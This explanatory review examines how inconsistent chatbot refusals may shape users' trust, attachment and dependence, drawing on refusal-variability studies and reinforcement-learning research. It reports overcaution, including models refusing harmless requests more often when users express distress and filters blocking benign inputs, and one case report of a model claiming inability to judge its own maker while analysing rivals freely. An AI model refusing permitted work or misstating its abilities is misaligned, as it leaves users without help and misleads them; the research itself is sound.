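# How inconsistent refusals in chatbots may affect user trust and attachment

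## The question and its terms

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are usually friendly and usually do what people ask. Sometimes they refuse, and they may refuse a request one day and grant it the next. Some users and researchers believe that this inconsistency affects people who bring their private troubles to a chatbot. They compare the chatbot to a slot machine that pays out now and then, or to a parent who is sometimes tender and sometimes distant. If these comparisons hold, unpredictable refusals should make users more attached to the chatbot and more anxious about it.

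Suppose a woman whose father has recently died writes to a chatbot on Monday night. She says she can't sleep and doesn't see the point of going to work, and she asks if they can talk about it. The chatbot answers at length and asks what her father was like. On Tuesday she writes much the same thing, but the chatbot replies with two sentences, saying that it can't help with this and giving her the number of a helpline.

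### Refusal and warmth

A refusal is a reply in which the chatbot does not do what the user asked, whether or not it gives a reason or an alternative. Tuesday's reply was a refusal because she asked for a conversation and got a helpline number, though the number may be useful to her. Partial compliance means doing a recognisable part of what the user asked and withholding the rest. The chatbot would have partially complied if it had talked about her father but declined to discuss her sleeping pills. Over-refusal means refusing a harmless request. Whether Tuesday's reply was an over-refusal is debatable, because seeing no point in work is ordinary after a death, but some suicidal people also write that way.

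The chatbot's responses on Monday and Tuesday together make an inconsistent refusal, since it granted and refused equivalent requests in a way the user could not predict. Unpredictability matters because if the chatbot turned down every such message after ten in the evening, she would soon learn to write earlier. The hour would then be what learning researchers call a discriminative cue, a signal of whether a behaviour will bring a reward now.

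Monday's reply was also warm, while Tuesday's was curt. Warmth here means friendly, caring or personal language, whether or not the chatbot complies. In *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), a model with generic warmth training complied in a friendly voice when asked for torture instructions. A second model, trained on disagreeable users and warm, de-escalating replies, warmly refused the same request. Some designers now write this separation into a chatbot's standing instructions. One prompt in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) describes warmth as "a style choice, not a truth modifier".

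So if the woman feels hurt on Tuesday, researchers can't tell from her hurt alone whether the "no" or its tone caused it. They also can't rely on users' reports alone to establish that the tone changed. When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would retire its model GPT-4o, thousands of users called the newer models cold and soulless. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) compared three generations of OpenAI models on 14 emotionally difficult conversations and found no change in empathy. The newest model tested was the smallest of its generation, so the result may not apply to the larger ones. Still, it is a reason to measure the chatbot's decision, its tone, and users' feelings separately.

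### Trust, attachment and dependence

Trust and attachment are easy to confuse because they grow together in a good friendship. Trust is a user's willingness to rely on the chatbot, based on expectations of how it will behave. Attachment is an emotional bond, shown by seeking closeness, turning to the other for comfort, and distress at separation. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026), a Harvard Business School working paper, uses these signs and adds a fourth from attachment theory, the "secure base", which is a bond that gives a person the confidence to get on with the rest of life. Experimenters need a narrower measure. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) used the sadness that users felt each week when their conversations with a chatbot ended as its core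 measure.

By Wednesday the woman has good reason to trust the chatbot less, since she can't tell how it will respond to a third message. She may also miss Monday's conversation badly, and open the app on the bus and again at lunch to see whether it will talk to her that way again. Her longing for the chatbot can grow even as she expects less of it, just as many people love someone they would not rely on.

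Users describe something similar in *Emotional Harm Through AI*, an undated discussion on OpenAI's community forum. One says ChatGPT's tone went flat without explanation, calls this a betrayal of trust, and reports spending about three days trying to work out what had gone wrong and how to get the old tone back. Another compares the altered chatbot to an unqualified substitute teacher and says they are still waiting for the real one, though "losing hope".

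Attachment does not always keep people using a chatbot, however. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) summarises a post by a Reddit user who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with one AI companion over more than a year. After an update made the companion more distant, the user felt rejected and manipulated. The user grieved for the companion, a sign of strong attachment, but still stopped using it altogether.

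Dependence means use that continues or grows even though the user enjoys it less or is harmed by it. "Liking" an experience and "wanting" more of it usually go together, and Kirk and colleagues look for the point at which wanting continues while liking declines. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* uses a broader questionnaire that covers loss of control, distress resembling withdrawal, and continued use despite bad consequences, but cautions against reading the score as a diagnosis. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, a systematic review of what happens when AI companions change or disappear, likewise finds that the evidence does not establish a clinical disorder.

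Researchers disagree about how readily attachment to a chatbot leads to dependence. According to *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), repeated attachment "enables dependency", and dependency is a predictable result of designing for attachment. De Freitas thinks attachment to a chatbot can be beneficial and sees the danger in bonds that the product makes insecure. If all attachment to chatbots is hazardous, inconsistent refusals are welcome insofar as they weaken it, but on De Freitas's view they could turn a harmless bond into a harmful one.

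### Four kinds of inconsistency

A chatbot's refusals can vary in four ways, and the comparison with slot machines and parents does not fit them equally well.

The simplest kind of inconsistency is variation between repeats of one prompt. The user sends the same words in a new conversation and gets a different outcome, because language models choose their words partly by chance. The flip rate is the share of prompts whose outcome (refuse, partly comply or comply) changes when someone runs the same prompt again. A change of wording alone does not count. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) tested how chatbots treat people with suicidal thoughts. Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most persistent in steering users towards professional help, yet no two of its 1,491 replies with text at one stage of the test were identical.

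Refusals also vary with wording and context. Perhaps the woman wrote on Monday that she saw no point in going to work, and on Tuesday that she saw no point in anything. To her these are the same message, but a safety system may treat the second as a warning sign. The refusal would then follow a rule, and a user who knew the rule could predict the refusal, but she has no way of seeing the rule.

A chatbot's behavior can also change within a single conversation. In the same test of suicide-related conversations, chatbots suggested professional help and the user declined. Some chatbots dropped the suggestion at once, so the user saw a boundary disappear the first time they resisted it. Across 17 chatbots, those that gave up the referral more readily were also more likely to present themselves as the user's support (a correlation of −0.74, counting only the reply to the user's first "no"). The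 shift can also run the other way, from closeness to a sudden safety message. Ni and Yang (2025) discuss this case in *Even GPT Can Reject Me*.

Finally, a company may change the product. In February 2023 the companion app Replika abruptly removed erotic roleplay after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about minors. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which was reportedly colder and less flattering than its predecessor. Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, describes a study in which De Freitas and colleagues examined 54,861 Reddit posts from around the time of the two updates. The share of negative posts rose from 13 to 38 percent on the Replika forums and from 20 to 33 percent on the ChatGPT forums. Users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else".

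An update of this sort happens once and goes in one direction, so it resembles a bereavement more than a slot machine that pays out at random. Reactions to updates can therefore show that users were already attached, but they are weak evidence that unpredictability caused the attachment. De Freitas tentatively connects the two, suggesting that updates create "an unreliable sense of support that may induce anxious attachment". One upheaval could leave a user waiting nervously for the next, but the posts don't establish that it does.

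### Who makes the claim, and whom it concerns

Users mostly make the claim in terms of relationships. The first poster in the OpenAI forum wrote that the change of tone "mimics" abandonment and recalled abusive relationships in their own past. Therapists have long used a similar idea about couples. *Intermittent reinforcement in relationships*, a post on a therapist's blog, gives a typical popular version, in which unpredictable warmth, alternating with withdrawal, produces an attachment that works more like addiction than like ordinary bonding. The post is about human partners, and a blog is not much of an authority, but many people will have met the idea in this form.

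Among researchers, De Freitas offers the version based on attachment. *Artificial intelligence dependency in college students*, a narrative review, offers one based on learning. It lists non-deterministic replies among the design features that may reinforce repeated use, relying on *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026), an analysis of Reddit posts by people who described themselves as hooked. Non-deterministic replies are a wider category than inconsistent refusals, since a chatbot that never refused anything would still give a different answer each time.

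Other specialists explain heavy use in nearly the opposite way. In *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* (2026), the psychiatrist Tamás Treuer and the psychologist Adrienne Incze argue that chatbots create "powerful reward schedules", but they attribute these to continuous availability and immediate personal feedback. Their illustrative patient is a 30-year-old woman who came to spend several hours a day with a chatbot and found it consistently empathic, unlike her husband. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* also identifies "predictable affirmation" as a reason people come back. If reliability keeps users coming back, unpredictable refusals should make them less likely to return. Both accounts could be true, each for different people, but designers would draw opposite conclusions from them.

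How many people this affects depends on which uses of chatbots are counted. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that in February 2026, 10 percent of American adults said they ever use chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4 percent for companionship. Among adults under 30, about one in five said they use them for emotional support, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026). Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) gives a higher figure, 27 percent of adult internet users in the United States, from a May 2026 survey that includes amusing oneself with a chatbot as companion use. In Britain, 33 percent of the 2,028 adults whom Kirk and colleagues recruited had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year,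 but only 8 percent did so weekly and 4 percent daily. Most of these users had turned to general-purpose assistants, and few to companion apps.

The American companion users answered separate questions about trust and feeling. Of these users, 46 percent had "complete" or "a lot" of trust in the information and advice they got, and 36 percent felt emotionally connected to at least one AI tool. While 24 percent would miss the tool a lot if they could no longer discuss personal matters with it, 36 percent would not miss it at all. Four percent said that their chatbot at times hurt their feelings. So only a minority are strongly attached, even among people who use chatbots this way, and any effect of refusals on attachment may be limited to that minority.

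### Four predictions

The claim that inconsistent refusals bind users and unsettle them contains several claims, which draw on separate bodies of research:

1. Users keep retrying after refusals. This comes from learning research, and specifically from work on intermittent reinforcement, which means rewarding a behaviour only some of the times it occurs.
2. Once the chatbot refuses a request every time, users who used to succeed now and then go on asking for longer than users who always succeeded. This too comes from learning research. The decline of a learned behaviour after rewards stop is called extinction, and the finding that it often takes longer after occasional rewards is the partial reinforcement extinction effect.
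3. Users grow more attached and more anxious. This comes from attachment research, where anxious attachment means a bond marked by worry about rejection and heightened efforts to get a response. (In infants the term is resistant or ambivalent attachment.) De Freitas draws on the same literature when he writes that inconsistently responsive figures can produce "hyperactivation", an intensified search for reassurance and closeness.
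4. Users trust the system less. This comes from trust research, on the ground that people rely less on a system whose behaviour they cannot foresee.

A fair test would compare two chatbots that refuse equally often, one predictably and the other unpredictably. If their refusal rates differed, any difference in trust or attachment might reflect how often users got what they wanted. No experiment appears to have made this comparison yet, so much of the case rests on analogies with animals, infants and couples.

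The predictions can also fail separately. Lower trust might drive people away before they retry, so the first prediction would fail because the fourth held. The third prediction has two parts, and a user could become more anxious without becoming more attached. Retrying also need not involve emotion. If the woman sends Tuesday's message again on Wednesday and gets an answer, she has correctly learned that a second attempt sometimes works. A programmer whose harmless request is refused will do the same thing and feel at most irritation.

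## How a chatbot's refusals come to vary

A chatbot produces a reply in several steps, and any of them can affect whether it refuses. When the bereaved woman sends a message, the company's software combines it with the conversation so far and a set of standing instructions that she never sees. A filter may check the combined text. The model then writes its reply one word at a time, partly by chance, and a second filter may check the result. The company had already trained the model to refuse some requests and grant others, and it may have replaced that model between Monday and Tuesday.

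### Training and the first word

Developers teach a model to refuse by rewarding the replies that human raters, or other models, prefer. The training signal is clear in extreme cases, since hardly anyone wants a chatbot to help build a bomb or refuse to give a soup recipe. For requests in between, raters disagree and written policies leave room for judgement, so a trained model can be almost equally inclined to refuse and to help. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, adds that this kind of training may do nothing to encourage the same decision each time.

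The first word or two of a reply often settle the matter, because each new word has to fit the words before it, and a reply that opens with "I can't" usually goes on to refuse. Miao, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *EmoRSS*, put a number on this leaning. They compare how probable a model makes a fixed set of refusing first words and an equal set of helpful ones, which amounts to

M(x) = ln(P_refuse(x) / P_help(x))

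For a message x, M is zero when both kinds of opening are equally likely and positive when a refusing one is more likely. Chance hardly affects the reply when M is far from zero, but when M is near zero, a single random draw can lead the chatbot to refuse a message on Monday and answer the same message on Tuesday.

### Chance in the choice of words

Larsen measured how often random word choice changes the outcome, giving 876 harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, a rough measure of its size). Each model answered each request 20 times, five times at each of four temperatures. Temperature sets how much randomness enters the choice of words. At 0 the model always picks the most likely word, and at 1 it draws words in proportion to their probabilities. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled all 70,080 replies as refusals, partial answers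 or compliance. The outcome changed at least once for 18 percent of requests in the most consistent model, Gemma 3 12B, and for 28 percent in the least consistent, Qwen3 8B.

A flip rate counts one stray reply in 20 the same as an even split. Larsen therefore also gives each request a Safety Stability Index:

SSI(p) = max_c(n_c) / N

Here p is the request, N is the number of replies, and n_c is the number of replies with outcome c, so the index is the share of replies that had the most common outcome. It is 1 when all the replies have the same outcome, and its lowest possible value for 20 replies is 7/20, or 0.35. One request for harmful instructions drew 3 refusals, 9 partial answers and 8 compliances, so it scored 9/20, or 0.45, which is close to the minimum. Two of its replies picked at random would differ in outcome about 65 percent of the time. Larsen calls a request unstable if it scores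 below 0.8, and only 7 to 12 percent of requests did, depending on the model.

The index is 0.55 both for eleven refusals with nine partial answers and for eleven refusals with nine full answers, though a user would surely notice the second mixture more.

The headline figure of 18 to 28 percent is higher than a user would see. A chatbot normally runs at one temperature, and the average flip rate over five tries was 7.8 percent with the temperature fixed at 0 and 19.4 percent with it fixed at 1. More tries also make a flip more likely. If a chatbot refuses a message 95 percent of the time, the chance of at least one different outcome is 64 percent over 20 tries, but a user who sends the message twice has less than a 10 percent chance of seeing the outcome change. Many of the flips were also between refusals and partial answers. When Larsen counted partial answers as refusals, the average flip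 rate fell from 24.9 to 11.4 percent.

### Small numerical differences

Even at temperature 0, where a chatbot picks the most likely next word instead of drawing one at random, the same message often gets different replies. A company's computers process many users' messages in batches, and the make-up of the batch changes the order in which the chips add long columns of numbers. The order slightly affects the rounding. If two words are almost equally likely, the rounding can change which one is chosen, and everything after that word may differ.

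*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) repeated its tests with random sampling switched off, and only 12 to 58 percent of replies were identical, depending on the model. Most of the changes were harmless rephrasings, and the verdict on whether the model had refused flipped in 1.0 to 4.3 percent of cases. Larsen found a higher rate of flips at temperature 0, between 5 and 12 percent, but some were labelling errors. At least nine of Qwen 2.5's 81 flips occurred because Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled identical texts differently.

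Commercial models can also vary in this way. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) tested chatbots by asking them to score the reliability of a pseudo-scientific statement about human populations. GPT-5.1 Chat, set to temperature 0, refused in 6 of 20 identical runs and gave a score in the other 14. In a later round, it refused in 3 of 20. Users cannot predict such a refusal, because it may depend on who else is using the service at that moment.

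### Which requests are unstable

Chatbots flip between refusing and complying most often when it is unclear whether a request is harmful. In Larsen's data, copyright was by far the least stable category. Its 112 requests had an average index of 0.568, and 89 percent of them were unstable. Requests for misinformation averaged 0.822, and requests about hacking averaged 0.862. Self-harm was the most stable category, with an average of 0.990 and no unstable requests, probably because developers give models clear guidance on it.

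This is limited evidence against the claim that inconsistent refusals make users more attached. Self-harm is the dangerous subject closest to what troubled users write about, but there were only 15 such requests, which Larsen picked out by keyword, and all came from collections of harmful requests. The woman's message is different because she describes her own state and asks for company, and it is unclear what her words mean. In Larsen's exploratory analysis, requests of several sentences were somewhat less stable (a correlation of −0.21), and requests containing plainly dangerous words were somewhat more stable (0.18). Her message has several sentences and no such words, which weakly suggests that messages like hers are less stable.

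Small open models may also be poor guides to the products people use. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested six commercial models from August 2026, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model received 7,664 prompts, most of them harmless ones that look dangerous. Jordan then repeated every refused prompt four times, except the openly harmful ones. Depending on the model, between 1.9 and 15.0 percent of the refused prompts drew both refusals and other replies. The rest nearly always drew the same kind of reply. Jordan used fewer repeats than Larsen and counted only replies that two labelling models agreed on, which would lower the figure, so the two studies don't prove that the commercial models are steadier. They do suggest that chance accounts for a modest part of the inconsistency that users of current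 products notice. Much of the rest may come from differences in the context around the request.

### Emotional wording

Miao and colleagues tested whether expressing distress changes how a model responds to a request. They took requests from four public test sets and made a second version of each by adding a first-person statement of distress before the unchanged request. The share of harmless requests that got no substantive answer rose from 18.23 to 21.35 percent for Llama 3.1 8B and from 5.73 to 22.92 percent for Qwen3 8B. The score M rose by 0.73 in Llama and 3.23 in Qwen, which multiplies the odds of the first word being a refusal by about 2 and 25, respectively. The statement of distress barely changed how the models treated harmful requests.

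In Miao and colleagues' example, the model offers only reassurance and ignores the question, which is a warm refusal as defined here. A user who wanted comfort more than an answer might not mind it, but someone in a panic asking about sleeping pills would. The effect was large in only one of two small models, so its size in commercial chatbots is unknown. If it also occurs in those chatbots, a user whose mood changes from day to day would get different treatment for the same question and be refused most often on their worst days.

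### The conversation so far

A model reads the whole conversation before each reply, so an earlier exchange can change its response to a later request. Jordan tested this on nine commercial models with 60 questions, each asking for one negative opinion about a type of real institution. The question either opened the conversation or came after the model had answered a harmless factual question on the same topic. The harmless opening made all nine models less likely to answer, by 3.7 to 34.5 percentage points (17.8 on average). With prompts from public test sets, the same kind of opening made no difference or made models slightly more likely to answer, so its effect depends on the request.

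An earlier refusal on an unrelated topic also changed the answer rate, lowering it by 11.8 to 30.5 points on five of the nine models and raising it on two. With the public prompts, it lowered the rate in every model that had at least 20 prompts to test. On many models, then, refusals within a conversation may come in runs, unlike the independent spins of a slot machine.

Nobody has properly measured how refusals vary over the long conversations that attached users have. *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models* (Lee, 2025) describes one 86-turn conversation with an unnamed commercial model. For about the first 30 turns, the model mostly did as Lee asked. As Lee asked more about the company that made it, it refused and remarked on its own role more often. It analysed other companies freely but said it lacked the information or the ability to judge its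 maker. When Lee pointed this out, the model agreed that it was "an obvious inconsistency" from the outside.

Lee's account is a case report in which Lee was both the user and the analyst, selected the material because it showed the pattern, and deliberately pressed the model about contradictions. Sensitive questions also accumulated as the conversation went on, so it is impossible to tell whether its length or its subject caused the refusals. Lee based the term "learned incapacity" on the psychology of learned helplessness, but it only labels the behaviour and is not a finding about the model's internal workings.

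### Personas and identities

Companion apps, and many users of general assistants, give the chatbot a character to play. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) studied two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and found that the persona affected whether the model expressed a refusal. A user who switches between a companion character and the plain assistant may therefore find that they refuse different requests.

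Refusals can also vary with the identity a prompt mentions. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested 15 identities on 16 open models. Their prompts asked how a person of a given identity would label a text, for example how offensive a Muslim would find it. When asked to rate politeness and offensiveness, the models refused on average 14.67 percent of the time if the prompt named a Black person, 12.34 percent for a White person, 8.43 percent for a transgender woman, 8.33 percent for a Muslim, 5.62 percent for a Christian and 4.32 percent for a man. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues see underlying bias in these gaps. The high figure for White people suggests that any mention of race made these models cautious.

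No user in this experiment said who they were, so the results don't show that chatbots refuse Black users more often than others. Chatbots might treat people who mention their own identity in passing quite differently. Identity also affected refusals less than the choice of model did. On the offensiveness task, Llama 2 13B refused 87.36 percent of the time and the newer Llama 3.2 3B refused 0.10 percent of the time.

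### Filters that block a reply

Many companies also run a separate filter, which can stop a message or a reply regardless of what the main model would have written. Filters can react to details that no user would think relevant. In *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 received the same forty digits with and without spaces between them. No requests were refused when the digits had no spaces, but 44 percent were refused when they did. Each refusal consisted of a code for "cyber" and no text. This pattern suggests, but does not prove, that the prompt alone triggered the block.

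*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) describes an even larger swing in Claude Opus 5.5. The researchers gave models stories on various themes and asked them to choose between a sure option and a gamble. In a story about autonomy, the filter refused 89 percent of calls when the gamble came first and 1 percent when the sure option came first. The refusals included no explanation, so the researchers couldn't find the cause. The earlier models Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 refused nothing in the same test.

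Yet filters may make refusals steadier in other respects. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 141 questions about protein design. Of the refusals by Anthropic's models, 99.8 percent carried the same reason code, which suggests a few standard templates more than case-by-case reasoning. When Weidener and colleagues varied the standing instructions on a set of 36 questions, the refusal rates of the two Anthropic models they tested changed by at most 6.7 percentage points, while those of three other companies' models changed by 26.7 to 86.7 points.

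A low flip rate can hide inconsistency that users notice. If a filter always blocks one phrasing of a request and always passes another, the flip rate is zero, yet the refusals still look random to a user who can't see the rule.

### A different model or a different app

The system that receives a message can also change from one day to the next. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* tested its pseudo-scientific statement on Claude Opus 4.1 through both the website and the interface that programmers use. The model refused in all 15 runs on the website, but the same version never refused through the programmers' interface and gave a score of 25 every time. GPT-5.2 Chat refused in none of its 20 runs, although the refusals of its predecessor, GPT-5.1 Chat, had varied. Refusal rates also differ across companies, ranging from 0.1 to 94.6 percent on identical questions in RefusalBench.

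Models also differ in how they object to a request. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, Jalal-Kamali (2026) gave six models mildly questionable tasks and told them to keep ethical considerations out of their reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7 did the task while objecting to the instruction in 17 of 100 cases and refused in 8. GPT-5 refused more often (16 cases) than it objected (5). The other four models almost never did either. A person who changes apps, or whose app changes models, has to learn how the new model responds. Sometimes the model changes mid-conversation, as when OpenAI began switching emotional conversations to another model.

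### What a refusal sounds like

Chatbots word their refusals fairly uniformly. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, collected 3,200 replies by giving 200 harmful prompts to 16 models. They classified the replies by whether the model did what the user asked, what reason it gave if it didn't, and how it phrased the refusal. The models declined in 77 percent of cases, complied fully in 17 percent and complied partially in 4 percent. In the remaining 2 percent, a filter blocked the request before the model could reply.

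Seventy percent of refusals gave the moral reason that the request was harmful, illegal or otherwise wrong. Another 23 percent gave no reason, 6 percent cited the model's rules and 1 percent cited a lack of ability. The difference matters to users because "my guidelines don't allow this" attributes the refusal to the company's rules, while "this would be wrong" is a judgement of their request.

The models also did little to soften their refusals. People who turn down a friend tend to apologise, hedge or lead up to the refusal with an explanation. Ninety percent of the models' refusals were explicit, only 3 percent led up to the refusal with an explanation, and none contained a hedge. Few expressed sympathy. However, 55 percent offered another topic or task, and 39 percent gave safer information or help.

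OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024 apologised in more than 90 percent of their refusals, but by early 2026 the figure was between 0 and 4 percent. GPT-4o, whose retirement upset many users, typically gave a short, apologetic refusal without a reason. GPT-5.3 was more likely to judge the request and suggest an alternative. Someone used to the older model would notice the change even if both models refused the same requests.

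The study used single harmful messages as prompts, so it didn't capture the loss of warmth when a chatbot refuses a request during an affectionate conversation, or the wording of refusals to harmless requests. But comparing these refusals with chatbots' usual friendly tone suggests what that change would be like. The chatbot that had asked about her father would become firm and somewhat official, and might recommend a helpline without apologizing. Models expressed sympathy and apologized most often when refusing requests about suicide and self-harm. Yet in about 40 percent of those refusals, they described the request or the intention behind it as wrong, although clinical staff are advised not to judge people who harm themselves.

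## Intermittent reinforcement, and whether refusals produce it

Some chatbot refusals depend on chance, as slot machine payouts do. People who make this comparison usually have in mind a finding from learning research that occasional rewards can make a behaviour very hard to give up. Psychologists have shown this many times, mostly with rats, pigeons and children working for food. Whether it applies to a chatbot depends on the kind of refusal and on what the user wants from it.

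### Schedules of reward

The American psychologist B. F. Skinner, in *The Experimental Analysis of Behavior*, calls a consequence reinforcing if it makes the behaviour before it more likely to happen again. *Schedules of Reinforcement* (2015), a reissue of his 1957 book with Charles Ferster, describes how he came to use occasional reinforcement. His rats had until then received either a food pellet for every press of a bar or no pellets at all. One Saturday afternoon he ran low on home-made pellets, so he began to reward no more than one press a minute.

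A schedule of reinforcement is the rule that determines which responses earn a reward. Under continuous reinforcement, every response does. A fixed-ratio schedule gives a reward after a set number of responses, such as every fifth, so the learner can in principle predict the next reward by counting. A variable-ratio schedule may also reward one response in five on average, but the number of responses needed changes from one reward to the next. Slot machines work roughly this way. Skinner's one-minute rule was an interval schedule, which rewards the first response after a certain time has passed, so responding faster gains nothing.

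A chatbot that grants borderline requests at random comes close to a variable-ratio schedule. If it grants one attempt in five, the next attempt has the same one-in-five chance of success no matter how many have already failed.

### When the rewards stop

The partial reinforcement extinction effect concerns what a learner does after rewards end. De Meyer, Beckers and colleagues (2019) demonstrated it in *Reinforcement Contingency Learning in Children with ADHD*, using a game modelled on the experiments with rats. They showed 111 children aged 8 to 12 a touchscreen with ten coloured balls and asked them to find the correct one. In one group, every press on the correct ball brought a thumbs-up and a sweet. In another, about one correct press in five brought the same reward, on a variable-ratio schedule. Once a child had earned 20 sweets, the rewards stopped without warning and the game ran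 for two more minutes.

In those two minutes, children who had received a sweet every time pressed the correct ball 7.0 times on average, compared with 19.6 times for those who had received one only sometimes. Children with and without ADHD persisted for about equally long.

Both groups also tried the other nine balls. Among children who had been rewarded every time, the old ball received 13 percent of presses, barely more than the 10 percent expected from random pressing. Among those rewarded occasionally, it received 27 percent. Even these more persistent children mostly pressed other balls, as a disappointed chatbot user might open a different app.

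Children on the lean schedule needed an average of 364 presses to collect their 20 sweets, while the others needed 81, so they may have persisted because they had practised longer. Van Fleet (1963), a thesis on lever-pulling in adults, suggests that practice is not the explanation. In two experiments, people kept pulling longer when a smaller share of their pulls had been rewarded, and the number of correct pulls during training made no difference.

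De Meyer and colleagues included a third group, who at first got a sweet after every correct press, then less and less often, until about one press in five earned one. These children learned the game faster than the group on the lean schedule (196 presses) and persisted just as long (19.4). If users respond the same way, a chatbot that gradually becomes stricter could leave them as persistent as one that was erratic from the start.

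The effect can also be modest. *Working Memory and Reinforcement Schedule Jointly Determine Reinforcement Learning in Children* describes an experiment that taught children a rule for a sequence of responses. When the rewards stopped, correct responses fell from 74.9 to 51.3 percent among children who had received continuous reward, and from 65.7 to 58.7 percent among those who had received partial reward. The partial-reward group had learned the rule less well and ended only about seven points ahead.

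### Frustration, memory and doubt

Psychologists disagree about why occasional rewards have this effect, and their explanations imply different things about chatbot users.

Abram Amsel attributed this persistence to frustration. Papini, Penagos-Corzo and Pérez-Acosta (2019) explain in *Avian Emotions* that Amsel saw frustration as the temporary state that follows when an animal expects a reward and does not get it. An animal on a partial schedule is often frustrated, carries on, and then finds food, so in time frustration becomes a signal to carry on. When the food stops for good, the animal feels frustrated and keeps trying. An animal that has found food every time has never learned to work through frustration, so the first few failures discourage it.

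Drug experiments support Amsel's explanation for rats, but less clearly for other species. Chlordiazepoxide, an anti-anxiety drug, abolishes the extinction effect in rats, but Papini and colleagues report that it only delays the effect in pigeons. Nicotine strengthens the effect in rats and abolishes it in pigeons. The same persistence may therefore have different causes in different species, which is a reason to be cautious about applying any one explanation to people.

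E. J. Capaldi explained the effect by memory. An animal on a partial schedule still remembers its last few failures when it finds food, so it learns that failures come before food. A series of failures that ends in success teaches it to tolerate another series of about that length. On this account, the woman who wrote about her father would be guided by the longest series of refusals she had ever got past. The time between attempts might matter too. Toads that ran down an alley for water showed the extinction effect with 15 seconds between runs but not with 300. Pigeons and quail, however, showed it with only one run a day, so the memory can last a day in some animals.

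Other psychologists think the learner can't tell that anything has changed. *Resistance to Extinction*, a university teaching chapter, traces this idea to Mowrer and Jones. *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear* (Gershman, Jones and colleagues, 2013) gives a modern version, in which the period without rewards looks much like the partially rewarded training before it. According to *Affective–associative two-process theory* (Lowe, Almér and colleagues, 2017), Randy Gallistel and John Gibbon proposed that animals track how many expected rewards have failed to arrive.

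The children who seemed more persistent in De Meyer's result gave up sooner if we count missing sweets instead of presses. They expected a sweet from one press in five, so their 19.6 presses amount to about 4 missing sweets. The children who expected a sweet every time made 7 presses and missed 7 sweets.

A company could test these explanations by announcing a new rule. If users keep asking only because they can't tell whether the rule has changed, the announcement should stop them. If they have learned to persist whenever they feel frustrated, some should keep asking even though they know the rule has changed.

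### How many refusals it takes to be sure

Suppose a chatbot grants a certain request with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance of n refusals in a row is then

(1 − p)^n

Now suppose the company bans the request altogether and tells nobody. The user sees one refusal after another and wonders whether this is a new rule or bad luck. A common statistical convention is to stop believing in luck when a run this long would have happened less than 5 percent of the time. For p below 1, that point comes at the first whole number n greater than

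ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

| Share of attempts granted before the ban | Refusals in a row needed |
|---|---|
| 100 percent | 1 |
| 90 percent | 2 |
| 50 percent | 5 |
| 20 percent | 14 |
| 5 percent | 59 |

A user whose request has always succeeded has reason to suspect, after one refusal, that it no longer works. If the request used to succeed half the time, four refusals in a row would still happen by chance 6 percent of the time, so the user would need a fifth to bring that chance below 5 percent. If it used to succeed 20 percent of the time, the user would need fourteen.

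The figures show that rarity and unpredictability are different. A single reply is hardest to predict when the chatbot grants half of all attempts, but a user takes longer to notice a later ban if the chatbot used to grant only a fifth. A chatbot that refuses 95 percent of attempts is quite predictable, yet a user who has learned that it grants one in 20 needs 59 refusals in a row to conclude that it no longer grants any.

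Unpredictability still has an effect of its own when the refusal rate stays the same. Suppose three chatbots each refuse 80 percent of requests. If the first grants requests at random, a user needs 14 refusals in a row to detect a ban. If the second grants exactly every fifth attempt, a user who knows the pattern can detect a ban at the fifth refusal in a row. If the third grants one clearly recognisable kind of request and refuses four others, a user can detect a ban from a single refusal of the permitted kind.

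The 5 percent threshold is a convention. It is not the probability that the rule is unchanged, which also depends on what the user believed beforehand. A user who thought there was a one in ten chance of a ban, and whose requests used to succeed half the time, should be about 78 percent sure of a ban after five refusals. The attempts also may not be independent. On many models, refusals tend to cluster within a conversation, so five refusals in one conversation are weaker evidence of a ban than five in separate conversations.

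A user who learns that a chatbot will refuse a request may not stop asking for good. Gershman and colleagues taught rats to fear a tone by pairing it with shocks, then played the tone without shocks until the rats mostly stopped freezing. In their second experiment, these rats froze for 13 percent of the tone by the end. After two more shocks the next day, delivered without the tone, they froze for 54 percent of it. Rats whose shocks had become gradually rarer went only from 26 to 32 percent. Fear of a shock is very different from hope of an answer, but if hope returns as easily, one answered request could lead a user to start asking again after weeks of refusals.

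### Where the effect weakens or reverses

Occasional rewards do not always make behaviour more durable than frequent ones do. John Nevin compared behaviour to a moving object, to which more frequent rewards add mass, making it harder to stop. In *Behavioral momentum and the Law of Effect*, Nevin and Grace (2000) apply this idea to clinical treatment, drug addiction and self-control.

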